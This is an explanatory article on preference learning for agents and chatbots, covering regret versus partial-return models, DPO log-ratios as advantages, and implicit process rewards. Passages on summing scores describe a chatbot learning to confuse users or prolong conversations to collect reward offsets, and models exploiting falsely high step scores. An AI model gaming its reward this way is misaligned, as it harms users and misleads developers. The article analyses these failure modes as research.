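People can understand the environment perfectly and still be wrong about the agent. Dandekar and colleagues gave the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but a car that sometimes swerves should take the long one.

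Dandekar's team proposed that people judge an action by its advantage under the policy they expect the agent to follow after training. This belief-based model replaces A* in the regret model with

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)

where Q and V are the values under the expected policy. Unlike the regret that Cho and his co-authors defined, it doesn't compare the agent with an optimal policy.

According to the team, people should also hold the beliefs that lead to the best policy the agent can achieve from the available pairs. If people could give unlimited comparisons without errors, and the agent could learn any policy, people should assume the agent will act optimally. If the data or the agent is limited, they should usually have accurate expectations about what the agent will be able to do.

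If a person's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal belief by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most δ / (1 - γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the loss is at most 10. It is usually smaller, because it depends on how often the agent visits the state where the estimate is wrong. The theorem behind this bound assumes that people compare single steps without error and that the agent stores a separate choice for each state.

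An experiment tested the idea on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The agent took random actions with a fixed probability, and a simulated person assumed a value for that probability, which could be wrong. The agent learned with CPL from comparisons of 100 random runs. The table shows the average returns.

| Randomness the person assumed | Actual: 0 | Actual: 0.1 | Actual: 0.3 | Actual: 0.5 |
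|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | -4.07 | -8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | -4.92 | -10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | -0.88 | -3.70 | -8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | -0.32 | -4.14 | -7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the highest return in three of the grid's four columns. The exception was a randomness of 0.1, where assuming a perfect agent gave a higher return. Overestimating the agent reduced the return much less than underestimating it. Assuming a perfect agent never reduced the return by more than 1.1 compared with the correct belief, while assuming that a perfect agent was imperfect reduced it by at least 4.4.

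These results may depend on learning a policy directly. Marklund and Van Roy proved that the advantage function of any policy μ, used as a reward, ranks policies correctly in the environment where people made their comparisons:

value of π with the advantage as reward = value of π with the true reward - value of μ with the true reward

The last term is the same for every π, so the best policy stays the best, even if the agent can learn only some policies. If the comparisons determine the advantages exactly and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses those advantages as the reward, people's beliefs about the agent should do no harm.

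Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a risky one that leads to a second choice, where one action wins 10 and the other loses 10. A person expects the agent to choose the losing action 60% of the time, so they value the risky option at -2. An agent that greedily follows the person's advantages always chooses the safe option. But the winning action has an advantage of 10 - (-2) = 12, so for an agent that adds up the advantages, taking the risk and then winning is worth -2 + 12 = 10 more than the safe option, and it correctly takes the risk. If the agent really does lose 60% of the time, the later advantages average 0.4 × 12 - 0.6 × 8 = 0, so the risky option is worth 2 less and the agent correctly chooses the safe one.

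This is an unexpected benefit of treating an advantage function as a reward. Dandekar's team did not test it, and estimation errors and offsets could outweigh it in practice.

The team also tested whether real people's beliefs about an agent affect their preferences. It randomly assigned participants to watch a video of a self-driving car driving well, a video of one drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. The participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, both cars drove legally along the same route, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously.

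The team collected data from 259 people and kept 46 in each group after attention checks and balancing. People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

This is reasonable evidence that a short video can change people's preferences, but weaker evidence that it does this by changing their beliefs about the car. Seeing a crash might just make people more cautious about driving in general. To check this, the team asked viewers which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated their answers for safety concerns. People who had seen the crash expressed more concern, but we would expect that under either explanation. The analysis also included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and the videos might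 have affected which answers those were. Nobody trained a car on the comparisons, so the study doesn't show whether more accurate beliefs would have produced a better policy.

Dandekar and colleagues recommended telling people about an agent's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour between rounds of training. Like the earlier attempts to steer people towards a preference model, this could be used to manipulate them, for example by hiding the agent's failures. The team therefore advised choosing clips that represent how the agent really behaves.

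## Language models trained on preferences

A conversation is also a sequence of decisions, and chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from people's comparisons of their replies. It matters here too whether the fitted score is a reward or an advantage, but which one it is depends on what we count as one decision.

### Turns and tokens

A language model writes its replies one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In describing a chatbot's task, we can treat either each token or the whole reply as a single decision.

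| | Turns of a conversation | Tokens within a reply |
|---|---|---|
| State | The conversation so far | The prompt and the reply so far |
| Action | A whole reply | The next token |
| What happens next | The user writes another message | The token joins the text |
| Role of chance | The user's message is unpredictable | None, apart from the model's own choices |

Knox and colleagues noted that people often confuse two ways of dividing a conversation into steps, by turn and by token. Their argument about chatbots concerns turns. Training programs work with tokens mainly because nobody can score every possible reply and pick the best. The learning algorithm receives a score of 0 for every token except the last, for which it receives the score of the whole reply.

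### Chat training as advantage learning

Developers usually ask people to compare two replies to the same conversation, so each segment is one turn long. The developers then train the model on each reply's fitted score without counting the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of γ = 0. According to Knox and colleagues, ChatGPT, its predecessor InstructGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2, among others, were trained this way.

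If the score is a reward, a discount factor of 0 needs justification, because a reply with a low reward now can make later replies much better. For example, if a user asks a tax question without naming a country, the chatbot can ask which country the user lives in, or guess and answer immediately.

| First reply | Reward now | Best expected reward later | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the country | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
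| Guess the country | 2 | 1 | 3 | -2 |

People who judge by partial return prefer the guess with probability logistic(2), or 0.88. A chatbot that learns a score from these preferences and considers each reply alone will guess, although asking leads to a better conversation. People who judge by regret prefer the question with the same probability. The fitted score is then an advantage, and the reply with the highest advantage is best for the whole conversation. The chatbot can therefore consider each reply alone, and the developers don't have to choose a discount factor.

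Knox and colleagues concluded that the regret model gives a more consistent account of chat training. This is a good argument about how to interpret the method, but not evidence about what labellers judge. Developers would run the same code under either interpretation, so the success of chatbots doesn't show that labellers think ahead. Another explanation for that success is that most conversations require little planning, so the best immediate reply is usually also the best overall.

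The regret interpretation also requires labellers to make difficult predictions. To prefer the question about the country, they have to imagine how the user will answer and how well the chatbot will use the answer. The evidence that people judge by regret comes mainly from small grids with known rewards, where looking ahead is much easier.

### Where the two models agree

If the conversation ends after one reply, there is no later reward, so the action value of the reply is its reward. Its advantage is that reward minus the value of the prompt. Suppose two summaries of the same article have rewards of 3 and 1, and the best possible summary has a reward of 4. The value of the prompt is then 4, and the two summaries have advantages of -1 and -3. The rewards differ by 2 and so do the advantages, so the reward-based and advantage-based preference models both predict that people prefer the first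 summary with probability 0.88.

The same is true of tokens, because two complete replies to one prompt start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and we already saw that the models agree in that case. For tasks such as summarising a single article, the regret and partial return models therefore predict the same comparisons.

The choice between the two preference models does matter when people compare unfinished replies. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, two half-written solutions to a maths problem both have a partial return of 0. The partial return model therefore predicts no preference between them, even if one already contains a fatal mistake, whereas the regret model predicts that people prefer the sound one. The same issue arises when people compare individual reasoning steps or replies in the middle of a conversation.

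### Adding up scores over a conversation

A developer who wants a chatbot to plan ahead might train it to maximise the total score of its replies. This can go wrong because the scores for each prompt can all be shifted by a different constant without affecting comparisons of replies to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, makes the same point about reward models for language.

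Let x be the conversation up to a reply y, and h(x) the offset. If people judge by regret, the learned score is A*(x, y) + h(x), and the total over n turns is

A*(x₁, y₁) + … + A*(xₙ, yₙ) + h(x₁) + … + h(xₙ)

The chatbot can't influence the first prompt, but its replies influence all the later ones. It can therefore raise its total by steering the user towards prompts with high offsets.

Suppose a user reports a bug in a program. If the chatbot fixes it, the user asks for help with the documentation. If the chatbot gives a confusing answer, the user asks for an explanation. By chance, the learned score has an offset of 0 for the documentation request and 3 for the explanation request.

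| First reply | Its advantage | Offset of the next prompt | Advantage of the best next reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give a confusing answer | -2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The chatbot learns to confuse the user. More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because every reply to that prompt has the same offset of 3. The offset is harmless if the chatbot optimizes each reply separately.

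The amounts added by potential-based shaping largely cancel over a conversation, but a free offset does not. The same problem arises if people judge by partial return, with the reward replacing A* in the formula.

An offset equal to the state value turns the advantages into action values, which already include all later rewards. Summing the action values over a conversation therefore counts a reward in the third turn three times. If the offsets are positive on average, the chatbot is also rewarded for prolonging the conversation, like the agents that avoided the end of a task.

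Adding up scores is safer when they have a fixed zero point. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) trains a model on a weighted sum of scores from each turn. Those scores measure how well the model has inferred a user's known preferences, so their zero point is fixed.

Another approach is to remove the offsets during training. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several replies to a prompt and subtracts their average score from each reply's score. This removes the offset if each sample is a single reply, but samples that are whole conversations share only their first prompt, so the later offsets remain. *FaithMed* (2026), a method for medical reasoning, compares individual steps with others from similar contexts. This should remove most of an offset that those contexts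 share, but it measures each step against the average of its group rather than the best available step.

Developers could also collect comparisons between replies to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that such comparisons significantly improved reward models, especially when replies to the same prompt were very similar. The paper presents them as a way to make the scores more accurate, but they would also restrict the offsets.

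Comparing whole conversations has a similar effect. In *InterMT* (2025), a project on conversations with text and images, people choose either between replies to the same history or between complete conversations that begin with the same question. Complete conversations usually differ in their later prompts, so the offsets of those prompts no longer cancel, and people's choices help to determine them. But because users are unpredictable, regret and partial return can now give different rankings. A labeller who judges by outcome may prefer a conversation in which the user happened to mention a crucial detail, even though the chatbot's replies were no better.

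Much recent work still compares replies to the same history. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), for example, generates several spoken replies to each message and uses automated scores to select a better and a worse one. Whether a model trained this way learns to plan depends on whether the scores reflect later turns.

Some preference data is labelled without judging individual replies. In *TurnWise* (2026), a study of training on longer conversations, a stronger model, such as GPT-4.1, wrote the preferred replies, and a weaker one, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the rejected ones. Neither regret nor partial return explains how such labels arise.

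### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate score. It is closely related to Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), but it uses a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training. DPO penalizes the model for departing from the reference. The penalty averages β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ.

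If π is the model in training, π_ref the reference, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

loss(π) = -Σ log logistic( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) - β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

The original derivation treats a whole reply as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss from individual tokens. The argument is the same as for CPL, with the penalty in place of the entropy bonus. For the best policy π*,

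β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) - V*(s)

Here V* includes future penalties. The right-hand side is what the token is worth minus the value of the state before it, so the log-ratio is an advantage. If we add it up over a complete reply, the values in the middle cancel and the value at the end is 0:

sum of log-ratios × β = total reward - V*(prompt)

The value of the prompt is the same for both replies in a pair, so it cancels in the loss.

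To see what the individual terms mean, suppose a solution to a maths problem has two steps, a setup and a result. A correct result earns a reward of 2 and is possible only after a correct setup. Everything else earns 0. The reference model chooses between two options with equal probability at each step, and β = 1.

| Solution | Log-ratio of the setup | Log-ratio of the result | Sum | Total reward |
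|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct setup, correct result | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Correct setup, wrong result | 0.48 | -1.43 | -0.95 | 0 |
| Wrong setup | -0.95 | 0 | -0.95 | 0 |

Each sum is the total reward minus 0.95, the value of the prompt. The log-ratios also show where a solution went wrong, even though the comparisons are only between complete solutions. Unlike the optimal advantages in earlier sections, the log-ratios can be positive. This is because the penalty keeps even the best policy from always taking the best step, so V* is lower than the reward of a perfect solution.

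The advantage here comes from the formula for the policy and is not evidence of how people judge. When people compare complete replies to the same prompt, they prefer the same ones whether they judge by partial return or by regret, so DPO learns the same policy in both cases.

This changes if people compare unfinished replies, such as the setups alone. If they judge by partial return, they choose each setup half the time, and DPO learns that a correct setup is no better than a wrong one. If they judge by regret, they choose the correct setup with probability logistic(1.43), or 0.81, and DPO learns the right policy. Rafailov and colleagues therefore limited their result to comparisons of replies that start in the same state and run to the end.

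One example used a summary of a post about a job interview, with the salary offer changed from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position changed to a management position. The log-ratios of a 2.8-billion-parameter model correctly identified these errors. This was a qualitative check on a few examples, so it doesn't show how reliably the method finds mistakes.

The team also used the theory to explain why searching for likely replies can help. For a fixed prompt, the most probable continuation under the best policy is the one with the highest penalised reward plus future value. When the model kept five candidate continuations while writing, instead of one, the share of its summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human favourite rose by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and their quality fell.

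The same theory explains why preferred replies often become less probable during DPO training. The average log-ratio over the reference model's own choices is minus the KL divergence between the two models, so it is negative whenever they differ. In the example, the average for the setup is (0.48 - 0.95) / 2, or about -0.24. If the reference model has learned to imitate the preferred replies, their log-ratios must therefore fall on average, so a negative sum of log-ratios doesn't mean that a reply is bad.

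### Rewards for tokens and reasoning steps

Researchers increasingly use these log-ratios as rewards for individual tokens or steps, often called implicit process rewards, so that they do not have to label every step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports that training only on labels for whole solutions produced useful step scores for maths problems, and that adding step labels brought no further improvement.

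However, the log-ratio shows how much a step changed the reply's prospects, which can differ from the reward for the step. In the example above, a correct setup has a reward of 0 but a log-ratio of 0.48. The comparisons can't determine when the reward is given either. A different reward function could give 1 for a correct setup, then another 1 for a correct result or -1 for a wrong one. Every solution would have the same total reward as before, so the log-ratios would not change.

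Researchers often need the advantage rather than the reward. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with DPO and used it to score every token, to find the ones that matter most for training. They then trained a larger model only on the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in preferred replies and the lowest in rejected ones. This worked better than the methods they compared it with, even when the larger model had up to 16.8 times as many parameters.

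In Yang and colleagues' derivation, the reward of a token is its log-ratio plus the value before the token, minus the value after it. They dropped the values because, over a whole reply, all of them cancel except the value of the prompt. They called the remaining log-ratio a reward, but it is an advantage, though still a valid way to divide the total among the tokens.

Using log-ratios as rewards in reinforcement learning is harmless in theory if the text is the whole environment, because they differ from the true reward only by potential-based shaping. In practice, errors can accumulate. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called PURE, whose designers argued that summing imperfect step rewards amplifies the errors and lets a model exploit steps with falsely high scores.

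Another source of error in log-ratios, described in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), is that training fits the total for a complete reply, but researchers then use the scores of unfinished ones. Unlimited data would determine both, but with limited data a model can get the totals right and divide them badly among the steps. According to *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), token scores often generalise poorly, and its method scores whole turns instead.

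Some process rewards are state values rather than advantages. For example, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score of a partial solution as the probability that the final answer will be correct. These scores are useful for choosing which partial solution to continue, but summing them over steps would reward longer solutions. Ten steps scored 0.8 each total 8, while three steps scored 0.9 each total 2.7, even though the shorter solution is more likely to be correct.

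Researchers can avoid this by scoring the change from one step to the next, as *MT-RewardTree* (2025) does for machine translation. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) uses a similar idea for reasoning. Its reward for a step is log(1 - h), where h is the probability that the step introduces the first mistake. These rewards add up to the log probability that the whole solution is correct. Like the optimal advantage, the reward is never positive, and it is 0 for a step that is certain to be correct.

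### Agents in unpredictable environments

Language models also browse the web, run programs and talk to users, all of which can respond unpredictably. The log-ratio then contains the average value of the next state instead of the value of the state that actually follows, so the values no longer cancel. Over a complete run, the sum becomes

sum of log-ratios × β = total reward - V*(start) - luck

Luck is the amount by which events turned out better than expected, as in the lottery example. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that, because of luck, the log-ratio no longer recovers the exact reward. The paper still proposes using the log-ratio to measure an agent's progress, by comparing a trained model with the version from before reinforcement learning.

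Regret and partial return can therefore rank even complete runs of the same task differently. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains a model with a preference loss on pairs of complete runs and proves that this is equivalent to adding up a score for each step. The equivalence holds in any environment, but the score is the advantage only if the preferences correct for luck. If a program labels whichever run succeeded as preferred, a reckless action that happened to work gets credit for the success.

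*SWEET-RL* (2025), a method for agents that work with people over several turns, explicitly aims to learn the advantage. It represents a turn's advantage as the average log-probability of its tokens and fits this average to preferences between whole runs. The same condition about luck applies. The program that learns the advantage also receives information the agent doesn't have, to help it judge which turns were useful.

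### A regret method for language models

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, from June 2026, adapts Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL) to text. Its method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), assumes that people judge a step by what they expect to follow and by what the model could have done instead. The regret of an action is

V*(s) - Qμ(s, a) = -β( log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) - D )

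Here μ is the policy that produced the reply, and D measures its later departures from the best policy, as in PPL. Unlike CPL and PPL, this formula includes a reference model. Without D, it is the same as DPO's formula.

The justification also differs. PPL's concern about mistaking a poor policy for bad luck doesn't apply to text, because adding a given token always produces the same result. The new paper's argument is instead based on psychological research into how people imagine future outcomes and alternatives.

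As in PPL, the program estimates D from what follows in the recording, here the later tokens of the reply. The score of token t is

β( log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ) + average over later tokens of log( π / μ ) )

A version called RePO_det sets μ to 1, as PPL does when the policy is unknown. Since μ doesn't change during training, using its actual value only adds a fixed number to each pair's comparison. The average over later tokens has a larger effect, because the last token appears in the average for every earlier token. In a reply of 300 tokens, the last token's log-probability counts about seven times as much as the first token's.

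The team trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For general questions, four other models wrote the replies, and GPT-5-mini scored them to produce about 16,000 pairs. For maths problems, each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. The table shows results from five tests, averaged over five runs. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another language model judges the replies, and the other three are maths tests. KTO is an earlier method that models how people weigh gains and losses.

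| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO_det |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 1.7B | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| GSM8K | 1.7B | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| GSM8K | 4B | 87.7 | 91.7 | 89.4 | 89.5 |
| MATH | 1.7B | 48.9 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| MATH | 4B | 56.3 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 64.0 |
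| Minerva | 1.7B | 15.1 | 16.4 | 20.5 | 20.0 |

RePO beat DPO in every row, but KTO, which doesn't use regret, usually did better still. In the five-run evaluation, KTO had the highest average in seven of the ten combinations of maths test and model size. The maths comparison with DPO is also uneven because the team tuned settings only for its own two methods, which used a learning rate ten times as high as the others.

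These experiments don't test whether people judge by regret, because no person compared the replies used for training. The labels described complete replies to the same prompt, and a maths label depended only on whether the final answer was correct, which is a judgement by return. DPO already uses the right preference model for such labels, so RePO's better results must have another cause, such as the settings or the extra weight on later tokens.

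One experiment did include unfinished replies. The team removed the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added pairs in which the full solution was preferred to the shortened one. On GSM8K, this raised the smaller model's accuracy with DPO from 72.6% to 77.7%, while its accuracy with RePO stayed at about 80%. The team concluded that RePO has a built-in preference for finished solutions.

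That conclusion is plausible, because the formula gives so much weight to the end of a reply. But the gain for DPO may be much smaller than it looks, because in the paper's main results DPO reached 77.3% on the same test without any shortened solutions. The program created these preferences by rule, so they don't show how a person would compare two unfinished arguments.
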